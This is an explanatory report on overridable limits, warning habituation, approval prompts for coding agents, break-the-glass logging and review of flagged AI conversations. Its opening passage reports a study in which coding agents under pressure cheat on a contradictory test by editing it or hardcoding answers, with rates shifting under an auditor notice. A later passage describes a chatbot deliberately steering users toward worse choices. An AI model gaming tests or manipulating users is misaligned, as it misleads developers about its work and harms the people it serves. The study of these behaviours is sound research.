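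The researchers put 1,260 agents, built on seven AI models, into 420 teams. Each agent had a small programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so code that followed the instructions would fail it. The agent could cheat by editing the test or by writing the expected wrong answer into its code. To add pressure, the researchers told each agent that its three previous attempts had failed. They also told the agents to work alone and not to discuss their tasks in the team's chat. Half of the teams received one more sentence, which said that a human auditor reviewed the chat.

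The researchers had predicted that the auditor would make agents discuss their tasks less. Instead, 6.3% of the agents who knew about the auditor posted about their own task, compared with 3.2% of the others. The numbers are small, about 40 agents against 20, but the increase appeared in five of the seven models.

Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and twelve were addressed to "the team lead". Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents saw the auditor as someone to report to rather than fear. These agents technically broke a rule, but most developers would rather hear about a broken test than have an agent keep quiet about it, so the doubling may not mean twice as much bad behaviour.

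Cheating was slightly less common in the monitored teams. A scripted teammate had either admitted to cheating, described an honest solution or said nothing, and the rate was lower with the auditor in all three cases:

| Scripted teammate | Cheating with auditor notice | Cheating without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted cheating | 62.4% | 70.0% |
| Described an honest solution | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Said nothing | 61.4% | 64.3% |

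The researchers had not set out to test this, so the comparison is exploratory. The notice also concerned the chat, not the code where the cheating took place. The averages don't show how little room some models had to change. With or without the notice, the two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did.

In an earlier study, Ozer and another colleague told agents that an auditor would review their changes to files, which was where the cheating happened. The notice had only weak effects. Telling agents that the written specification took priority over the tests worked better, because it settled which to follow before they made their first attempt.

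## How quickly do people stop heeding warnings?

People start to pay less attention to a warning the second time they see it, and someone who has approved fifty prompts in a row may barely read the next one. But most browser users still turn back when warned that a site is dangerous, perhaps because such warnings are nearly always right.

Inattention is a bigger problem for an overridable limit than for a hard block, which stops people whether or not they read it. Someone who clicks through a warning without reading it misses the notice that the provider keeps a record, so the record can't deter her. The log entry is also weaker evidence against her, because she clicked by reflex without deciding to override the limit.

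### What repetition does to attention

*Habituation* is the decline in attention and response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. When people first see something, they form a mental model of it. The next time, the brain automatically compares what they see with the model and responds less if the two match. If they differ, attention returns. The model also fades with time, so people respond more strongly after a break, though a single day is usually too short for a full recovery.

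In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to scan people as they looked at warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell dramatically after only the second viewing. An earlier fMRI study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity declined similarly for pictures of ordinary software, though the decline was more severe for security warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works and not from laziness or carelessness, which would mean that conscientious security engineers habituate too.

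Vance and colleagues then studied 15 adults in their late teens and twenties over five consecutive days. Participants lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 different warnings that each appeared four times, and they rated how serious each warning was. The researchers counted *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average number per viewing fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%.

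Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations each time they saw a warning again, a drop of about 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. By the next day, they had regained about 0.37 fixations, roughly half of the loss. The scans showed no reliable recovery on the fifth day, so rest might help less as the week goes on. The evidence for a steady decline in recovery is weak, though, because the decline appeared only in the eye-tracking data.

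Half of the warnings in this experiment changed appearance each time, by gaining a symbol, turning red, jiggling or zooming in. These four variations had held attention best out of twelve in earlier tests. Within a day, each repeat reduced fixations on a changing warning by about 0.20, compared with 0.31 for an unchanging one, so attention to changing warnings fell about a third more slowly. Across the whole week, it fell only about a fifth more slowly. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) had also found that people habituate less to changing warnings, using an eye tracker in a single laboratory session.

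A person can look at a warning and still ignore it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. Participants installed apps on their own phones and tablets and saw an average of about five warnings a day about the permissions the apps requested. People who always saw the same design heeded the warnings substantially less by the end. The decline was slower among people who saw changing designs, and they still heeded most warnings after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) says the changes helped people heed warnings "20 percent more of the time", which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more often.

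In theory, habituation should also spread to new warnings that resemble old ones, because they match the same mental model. The evidence for this is less direct. Vance and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. However, people aren't very reliable judges of why they ignored something. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. A coding agent's approval prompt has the same weakness, since it can look almost identical whether the command lists files or deletes them.

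### Browser warnings that people still heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested whether people who use browsers every day ignore most of their warnings, as they would if repetition were all that mattered. The study used Google Chrome's and Mozilla Firefox's own usage reports to count how often people clicked through warnings. The reports covered more than 25 million real warnings, almost all from May and June 2013.

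| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A certificate is a site's proof of identity. When a browser can't verify one, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has set up the server incorrectly. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which such mistakes triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. By contrast, nearly all the warnings about malicious software and fake sites were correct.

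This difference in accuracy probably explains more of Chrome's 70% than repetition does. Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings showed an average of 3.7 in about five weeks, while those that showed any malware warnings showed 2.8, though these averages may hide a few people who saw dozens. Someone who has clicked through several certificate warnings without harm has good reason to take the next one less seriously, but may then treat a real attack the same way.

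There are still signs that people tire of warnings they see often. In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, typically after about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through those 57.4% of the time, taking about a second longer. However, an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before, so the warning may surprise people more.

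Technical skill doesn't seem to make people more likely to heed warnings. Users of Chrome's most experimental version, which mainly attracts developers and enthusiasts, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of the warnings about fake sites and Windows users only 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against a fake site. Akhawe and Felt didn't measure skill directly, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning. But the results give some reason to doubt that software developers will be especially careful with an AI agent's prompts.

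Users also clicked through a much larger share of Chrome's certificate warnings than of Firefox's, so a better design might help. Part of the gap, however, comes from how often each browser repeated a warning. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Suppose a user turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record a click-through rate of 50% and Chrome one of 90%, for the same behaviour. Chrome also used hard blocks on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its users could override only the warnings on less sensitive ones. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers.

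Felt and colleagues tested the effect of design by randomly showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. In the ten-day experiment, which covered 130,754 warnings, the copy cut the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. They concluded that design explains between 12 and 20 percentage points of the gap between the two browsers. The higher figure accounts for Firefox's final confirmation window, which the copy left out.

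Most of the individual features that Felt and colleagues tested had little or no effect. The copied warning required two clicks, but 98% of people who made the first also made the second. A drawing of a policeman staring at the user left the click-through rate at 68.9%, and one of a criminal lowered it only to 66.5%. According to the accountability theory described earlier, a sense of being watched should restrain people, but a picture evidently isn't enough. Giving the copied warning Google's own colours and buttons made no difference either. By elimination, Felt and colleagues attribute the copied warning's effect to its wording, layout or default button.

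The improved warning didn't lose its effect during the ten days, even among people who saw it more than once. That is encouraging, but people who see a few warnings in ten days have little chance to get used to them.

Google has since tried to limit how often warnings repeat. Under the default setting it announced for Chrome from October 2026, the browser requires the user's permission before opening a public website that doesn't encrypt its traffic, but only if the site is new to her or she hasn't visited it recently. If she visits the site regularly, her earlier choice to open it in effect serves as standing permission for that site alone.

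### Approving an AI agent's commands

Coding agents ask for permission much more often than browsers do. Anthropic says Claude Code users can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The 97% approval rate discussed earlier can't show whether users read the prompts.

The planted-command test mentioned earlier gives a better idea of how quickly this happens. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

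The share of testers who caught a dangerous command fell from 17% to 5% within one session, a fast decline that fits the laboratory research. But 83% missed the command even early on, so habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failures. Some testers may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work, and others may have seen no reason to protect an environment that contained nothing of theirs. The decline itself is also somewhat uncertain because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

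Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). A developer working on her own company's database has more to lose than a paid tester and would probably stop more than the testers' 13.6%. The real gap is therefore likely to be smaller, but developers would have to do far better than the testers to match the classifier. The testers also refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they added almost nothing as a second check.

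Many users have stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

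62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. This isn't always careless, since a developer who runs the agent on a disposable machine may have nothing to lose. But unlike Chrome's exceptions for familiar websites, a rule that allows all Python programs covers commands the user has never seen.

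Developers report the same drift. For their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said careful review defeated the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another admitted to no longer caring once the requests began to look alike.

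However, like browser users, they pay attention selectively. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Skimming safe requests and stopping at dangerous ones is, in principle, a good use of time. But 47.7% of respondents believed they read requests carefully, while nearly all of Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command after 50 prompts. Although the two groups differ, people who have become habituated to prompts may not realize it.

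### Reviewing AI-written code

People may also become less strict when they have hours to decide. *Habituation at the Gate* covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code submissions to public software projects over seven months in 2025. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. These rates are much lower than Claude Code's 97% partly because reviewers can also request changes or just leave a comment.

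The 14.5-point rise is the difference between the two extremes. Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's history, the approval rate rose 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

Several checks make habituation a plausible explanation. People wrote 22% fewer comments per review and 28% fewer words in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The size of the submissions hardly changed, so the work wasn't obviously getting easier. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, because approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Leniency may also spread from one agent to another, since people who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts. That comparison rests on only 75 pairs of reviewers and agents.

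But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the period, and nobody measured the quality of their code. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog, and busy reviewers may check code less carefully even if they have not habituated. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that scrutiny fell, but weaker evidence that it fell too far.

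### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to show prompts only for actions that matter, which is the aim of auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses auto mode and for what. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of harm.

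Another approach is to let each approval cover more actions, within limits. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool for agents that use outside services such as email. If an agent tries to search for prices in a sales folder, the user can allow all searches in that folder. ConLeash then doesn't prompt the user again until the agent tries to search somewhere else, such as the user's home directory.

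In 50 real agent sessions containing 1,435 actions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed such a boundary. A tool that asked only about the crossings would show the user about 6 prompts per session, compared with 29 if it asked about every action. In a test with 16 people, 15 preferred ConLeash to ordinary permission prompts, and participants granted its limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary version. These results don't show whether people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them, which is the main reason to expect a benefit.

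Rules that users write themselves may work less well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that simulated a day of agent actions. People who could set rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them, and they stopped fewer of the excess actions than people who were asked to approve each action as it came.

### Making warnings harder to ignore

Where prompts have to stay, a provider could vary their appearance. The phone experiment is good evidence that this slows habituation at about five warnings a day. Nobody appears to have tested it on AI approval prompts, which can arrive fifty at a time, and a prompt that jiggles every few seconds would soon annoy people. Varying the appearance also wouldn't reduce false alarms. If most of a classifier's warnings are wrong, users who pay full attention will learn faster that they can ignore them.

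Requiring a written answer seems a stronger remedy, because typing a reason is harder to do by reflex than clicking. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Watchdog* with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot tried to manipulate them at ten points, for example by praising a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the one nearby. In two of the five groups, an animated dog barked when a classifier detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

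| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning clearly worked better than no warning, though the researchers had predicted that the written reply would work best. In the hotel example, half of the people without a warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning. With 30 people per group, chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of warning, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a typed reply makes a warning less effective. The result is consistent with Strom's painkiller trial, in which asking clinicians for a reason made no measurable difference.

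One reason may be that the warnings appeared too often. Given the classifier's error rates, each person in these two groups saw about 13 warnings in a study that took 30 to 40 minutes. The system accepted any text as a reply, so people may have typed anything just to continue. A provider that asked for a reason only once a month might get more thoughtful answers. The experiment measured whether people resisted a manipulative chatbot, but someone who wants to misuse a chatbot has a different motive for ignoring a warning.

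Warnings that don't interrupt people annoy them least, but they seem to change what people notice more than what they do. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that checked each response for problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. For the first week, it recorded problems silently. In the second, it showed a small coloured label beneath each response, which users could click for an explanation or ignore.

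Of the 45 participants, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their conversations changed much less. After a flagged response, participants asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants could earn up to $40 for rating the notices, which gave them more reason to pay attention than they would have in ordinary use. On the other hand, the extension flagged 44% of responses in the second week, which may be too many for people to take seriously.

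The notices may even have made some people less careful. Participants reported doing each of the survey's five kinds of checking less often in the second week, although only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically reliable. Several treated the extension as a safety net, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". If an AI provider warns about some requests, users could likewise become less careful with the rest. A developer, for example, may assume that somebody has checked a command that runs without a prompt.

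## What happens to the record after an override?

An override leaves a log entry whether or not the person read the warning. They can be sanctioned for it only if someone opens the entry, works out from it whether the override was improper, and acts on the answer. In the earlier example, the salesman's chance of a sanction was the chance that all three steps happened, but every number there was invented. Hospitals have real evidence about some of these steps, because for at least twenty years they have let staff open patient files that are normally off limits to them, as long as the system records it.

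### Breaking the glass

This arrangement is called *break-the-glass access*. A user can take emergency access without prior approval, and the system records it for later review. *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) explains that the name refers to the barrier in front of a fire extinguisher, which anyone can smash but not without being noticed. Hospitals need something like it because nobody can predict the course of care well enough to write strict access rules for it, according to *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis.

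Tasali and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Dean Povey, whose work on what he called optimistic security is among the earliest on the subject. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, imagines an employee who comes in early on the day of a deadline and can't print her proposal because somebody has changed the printer's settings. She could fix them, but the rules forbid it and the administrator can't be found. Povey argues that security systems account for the risk of granting access but rarely for the risk of refusing it. He would still block plainly dangerous actions but let questionable ones go ahead and leave a record. An administrator who later disagreed could undo the change, explain the mistake, punish the user or withdraw the privilege.

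Povey says this approach assumes that most users are trustworthy, that they rarely need exceptions, and that the administrator can repair any damage. He thought it might suit health care, where people work together under time pressure, but not accounting systems, where the risk of fraud is too great.

The assumption about repair doesn't fit patient files well. An administrator can restore a printer's settings, but can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a nurse who has read it. An AI provider also can't take back an exploit that a thief has copied. When the harm is permanent, a log can only deter people beforehand or help to stop them next time.

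### When everyone breaks the glass

Exceptions may not be rare either. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital's patient record system. Staff used exceptions so often, and so widely across the hospital, that Rostad and Edsberg thought the word no longer fitted.

They also judged that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse. It was enormous, and the reasons staff gave for opening files were either standard ones that the system supplied or too vague to help. The poor reasons are the more serious problem, because a hospital can hire more auditors to deal with the volume, but even a careful auditor can't tell from a standard reason whether a doctor misused a file. She has to ask the doctor or look for evidence elsewhere.

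The log was also useful because some staff had written informative reasons, which Rostad and Edsberg could use to begin working out how the hospital might meet the same needs without exceptions. An AI provider could read its overrides for the same purpose. If most people who click past a cybersecurity warning say they are testing their own company's software, and most of them are telling the truth, the restriction is stopping the wrong people.

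Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists see patients' genetic information. From May 2009, anyone outside that group who tried to open a genetic report at the São João hospital in Porto saw a window that explained the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013) counted 5,608 such attempts in the hospital's log up to the end of 2012. People continued in 3,071 of them (55%) and gave up in the rest.

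Ferreira and colleagues count the 45% as accesses that the window prevented, but there are reasons to doubt that the recorded limit worked this well. In 93% of the cases where people gave up, they closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline, so some may have taken the window for a fault and tried again. The person who overrode most often in 2011 and 2012 gave up on 42% of attempts both in those years and in the two years before. It seems unlikely that the same warning kept deterring one person at that rate for almost four years.

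People outside the group opened a total of about 47 genetic reports a month before the window and about 70 afterwards. But the hospital had nearly three times as many of these reports by then, so the number opened might have risen further without the window.

| Reason for going ahead | Accesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need to see the report (standard reason) | 1,229 | 40% |
| Belongs, or should belong, to the authorised group (standard reason) | 834 | 27% |
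| A reason in the person's own words | 1,008 | 33% |

About half of those who wrote their own reason said that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. Six left the compulsory box empty.

The three heaviest users of the override each relied on one explanation. One chose urgency for 134 of 137 accesses, another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times, and the third typed 124 times that they had requested the test. This repetition is not evidence of misuse, because a specialist whom the hospital had left off its list by mistake would have to claim membership every time. But a curious colleague who had found a reason that worked would leave the same record.

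Ferreira and colleagues suggest replacing the standard reasons with a single box for the person's own words. It might help more to ask for a reason that another record can confirm, since nobody can check "urgent" two months later. The hospital can compare "I requested this test" with its own test orders, perhaps automatically, and a head of department can say who belongs to the group.

### The arithmetic of review

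Suppose an organisation records 10,000 overrides a month, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. That comes to

10,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 833 hours

or about five full-time staff. A large hospital or an AI company could afford five people, so the cost of reading is not by itself a decisive objection.

A bigger problem is that most of the reviewers' suspicions may be mistaken. Suppose 1% of 10,000 monthly overrides are improper, and the reviewers recognise 90% of those but also wrongly suspect 5% of the proper ones. They will then suspect 90 overrides rightly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of their suspicions will fall on people who acted properly. If settling each case takes an hour of talking to the person and their manager, the organisation needs another 585 hours a month.

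Routine overrides hide improper ones in this way even when reviewers are good at their work, and reviewers may also get worse at it. They would see one improper case in every hundred, and the people in the previous section who reviewed AI agents' code seem to have become more lenient after a few dozen reviews each.

The most effective remedy may be to make routine overrides unnecessary. Suppose the organisation corrects its access rules so that 9,000 of the 9,900 proper overrides never happen. Reading the records of the remaining overrides takes 83 hours, and the same reviewers now correctly suspect 90 people and wrongly suspect only 45. A false claim of urgency is also easier to notice when colleagues aren't making the same claim every day.

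*Sampling* takes even less time. Checking a random 2% of the 10,000 takes about 17 hours. If someone makes 50 improper overrides, a reviewer has a 64% chance of seeing at least one, but if they make only one, the chance is 2%. Sampling therefore suits a hospital worried about habitual snooping better than an AI provider worried about a thief who needs one working exploit.

Software can instead rank the entries by how unusual they are, so that a nurse's access to the file of a patient on a distant ward would appear near the top. If the top 500 entries contained half of the improper overrides, reviewers could find up to 50 of them in 42 hours, compared with about 5 in a random 500. But the ranking needs a normal pattern to compare against. In a hospital where staff from every ward override access limits every day, the nurse's access may not look unusual.

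Tasali and colleagues propose reducing the number of separate entries. Existing systems usually require a new override for each record or device, but theirs opens one session for one patient, lasting until a clinician ends it. A reviewer could then judge the whole emergency at once, and the software could check much of it automatically. The researchers tested the logic of their rules but not a working system. Also, if nobody remembered to close a session, the file would stay open long after the emergency.

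An AI model could read all 10,000 entries, and it might do so better than a tired person, since Anthropic's classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. That would remove most of the 833 hours, but someone would still have to resolve the false alarms. The model also can't learn anything from the word "urgent" unless it can see the staff rota, the appointments and the test orders as well.

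### An email the same night

Prompt personal contact has the best evidence behind it. Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 staff who had, without permission, opened the records of patients they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night, telling them that it had identified them as opening a record without a known work reason and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. It did not contact the other 225.

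*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports that 4 of the 219 employees (2%) who were warned by email after accessing records without permission did it again during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who were not warned. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warned employees were reacting to being noticed and to whatever consequences they feared.

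This effect is far larger than the effect of the warnings on GetFit. One likely reason is that an email about a specific access shows people that someone is checking, while a general warning leaves them unsure. Speed probably mattered too. Of the 326 repeat accesses among staff who received no email, 88 came within ten days of the first, so a monthly log review would have come too late to prevent many of them.

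The kind of offence may also explain some of it. In 313 of those 326 repeats, the employee went back to the same patient's record. That looks more like following the illness of a relative or colleague than like theft, and some of these staff may not have realised that the rule applied to their own family. The email may have worked partly by telling them that it did. Prompt contact had little effect on the doctors who ignored advice about *C. difficile* tests, but they presumably thought they were right.

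The trial's title describes it as nonrandomised, but according to its methods section, the people who received the email were chosen at random. The section also mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which evidently belongs to a different paper. Culbertson is chief executive of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records and promoted the result in *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees' Unauthorized Access*. None of this could easily produce a gap between 4 people and 90, but it would be good for another hospital to repeat the trial.

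An employer that records AI overrides could easily copy the method, and the salesman would probably take such an email seriously. A public provider would have more trouble, because an AI classifier would also trigger emails wrongly accusing security engineers, whereas every access in the trial turned out to be a real breach.

Telling staff in advance that someone reads the log takes even less effort. It is the first item in *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), which also advises employers to explain the possible consequences of unauthorised reading. More monitoring may not make threats of punishment more effective, though. In *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one Taiwanese medical centre, the more closely staff felt monitored, the less the certainty of punishment affected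 their intention to comply. People who feel watched may need no further threat, but the survey measured only intentions.

### What OpenAI does with flagged conversations

A company that runs a public chatbot can close a user's account or tell the police, but it can't discipline users as a hospital disciplines staff. OpenAI's published description of its practice includes both steps, though it covers conversations that its software flags, whether or not the user overrode anything.

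According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag signs of misuse for trained staff to review. The staff also look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can miss what someone intends. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop them opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Users can appeal, and OpenAI reverses the decision if the appeal succeeds, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*.

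In the best-known case, the record reached the right people, but they disagreed about what to do. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose user had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated the case and some urged their leaders to alert the police, but OpenAI only banned the account (first reported by the Wall Street Journal and recounted in Seal, 2026, *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*). In February 2026 the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

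OpenAI said the conversations hadn't met its threshold for a referral. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps the threshold high partly because unannounced police visits to people's homes can be distressing. The ban also had a drawback, since OpenAI could learn nothing more from the closed account.

Another case shows how hard such records are to interpret. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, summarising later reporting by the Journal, describes a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI decided not to report him either, and as far as its employees know, he has not hurt anyone. The company's investigators wanted to refer many more cases to the police than the 15 to 30 a year it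 was then sending, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy.

OpenAI now says it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account, and it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is at least 26 times the earlier rate. OpenAI has not broken the figure down, so outsiders can't tell how many of those people were dangerous. It plans to publish its first regular report on the subject in early 2027.

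OpenAI also suspended accounts without referral in cases other than threats of shootings. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relates a 2026 Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, and that OpenAI suspended their accounts. It did not inform the American authorities. Federal law gave it no general duty to do so, according to Newsbeast's *Άκρως ανησυχητικό δημοσίευμα από τη Wall Street Journal*, a Greek summary of the same report, although members of Congress from both parties have proposed one.

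OpenAI makes far more reports of child sexual exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 sent to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. Federal law requires these reports, and software can often match an uploaded file to a known illegal image, so the record needs much less interpretation than a violent story does.

Legal liability may discourage companies from screening conversations at all. By September 2026, people affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting had filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI, and the province had filed its own. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*, points out that a provider that screens conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looked. He wants companies to choose the reviewers and their criteria beforehand, and to keep a record of each reviewer's decisions that nobody can alter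 afterwards.

Some consequences need no reviewer. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Like the hospital's email, this response is quick and fairly mild. It will be hard to judge whether it works as well until OpenAI publishes how many chats it ends and what those users do next.

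### What review costs legitimate users

If reviewers read all 10,000 overrides in the example, they read about 9,900 that they had no good reason to see. The security engineer's request describes an unrepaired flaw in her company's payment software, and her employer may not want even a trustworthy stranger at an AI company to know about it.

Many users object to having staff review their conversations. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that staff reviewed some conversations and might pass them to the police. OpenAI says it limits what its safety reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. But removing personal details from conversations is difficult. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* describes a separate programme in which contractors read users' chats to improve the model's answers, not to look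 for misuse. A filter first removes names and addresses, but OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss less common identifying details.

A stored record can also reach people other than the provider's reviewers. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' data and 620 for other information about them. Many of those requests may have been well founded, but a user who gives a candid reason for an override can't know who will read it.

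Ranking and sampling reduce the loss of privacy, because most entries then go unread. Deleting records after a few months would reduce it further, but reviewers would then miss people who misuse the system only occasionally. Some loss of privacy is unavoidable with recorded overrides, since they deter people only if somebody might read the record. A hard block can work without any record, as banknote detection does.

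## What do people do when a limit stands in their way?

People who meet a limit can give up, override it, ask someone to lift it or find another way to get what they wanted. A reviewer who reads the log will see the overrides but usually not the other responses. Neither a nurse who borrows a colleague's account to treat her patient nor a thief who switches to another company's AI model leaves an entry under their own name.

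The nurse's response is a *workaround*, a way of getting a task done that departs from the designers' intended procedure. Research on workarounds mostly concerns legitimate users in offices and hospitals.

### Security rules that get in the way of work

In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. Most held junior or lower management posts, in departments from marketing to network maintenance. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. The interviewers asked about the company's security policies but did not encourage anyone to admit breaking them.

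| What employees told the interviewers | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| They knew that the information they handled was important | 118 |
| They took active steps to protect it | 108 |
| A security measure had blocked their main task | 53 |
| They had then turned to practices the company did not prescribe | 43 |
| They had devised their own solution because IT support was slow | 38 |
| People used colleagues' accounts to get access quickly | 13 |

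If all 43 were among the 53, about four in five people whose work was blocked found another way to do it. One interviewee described a new team member who waited four months for his own access and got it when he was about to leave. Until then he used other people's logins, so the company's logs would have shown his work under their names.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term *shadow security* for the arrangements staff make themselves when they care about security but think they can't follow the official rules. The security department usually can't see these arrangements. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the file afterwards, which seemed a sensible compromise but may not have protected the data. Line managers often went along with these arrangements because they too wanted the work done. Eight employees said the company seemed to ignore the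 security concerns they raised, so it may have had little idea which of its rules were causing trouble.

These are counts of what volunteers at one company chose to mention. They may be too high if people with a grievance were keener to take part, or too low if others kept quiet about breaking rules despite the researchers' promise of anonymity.

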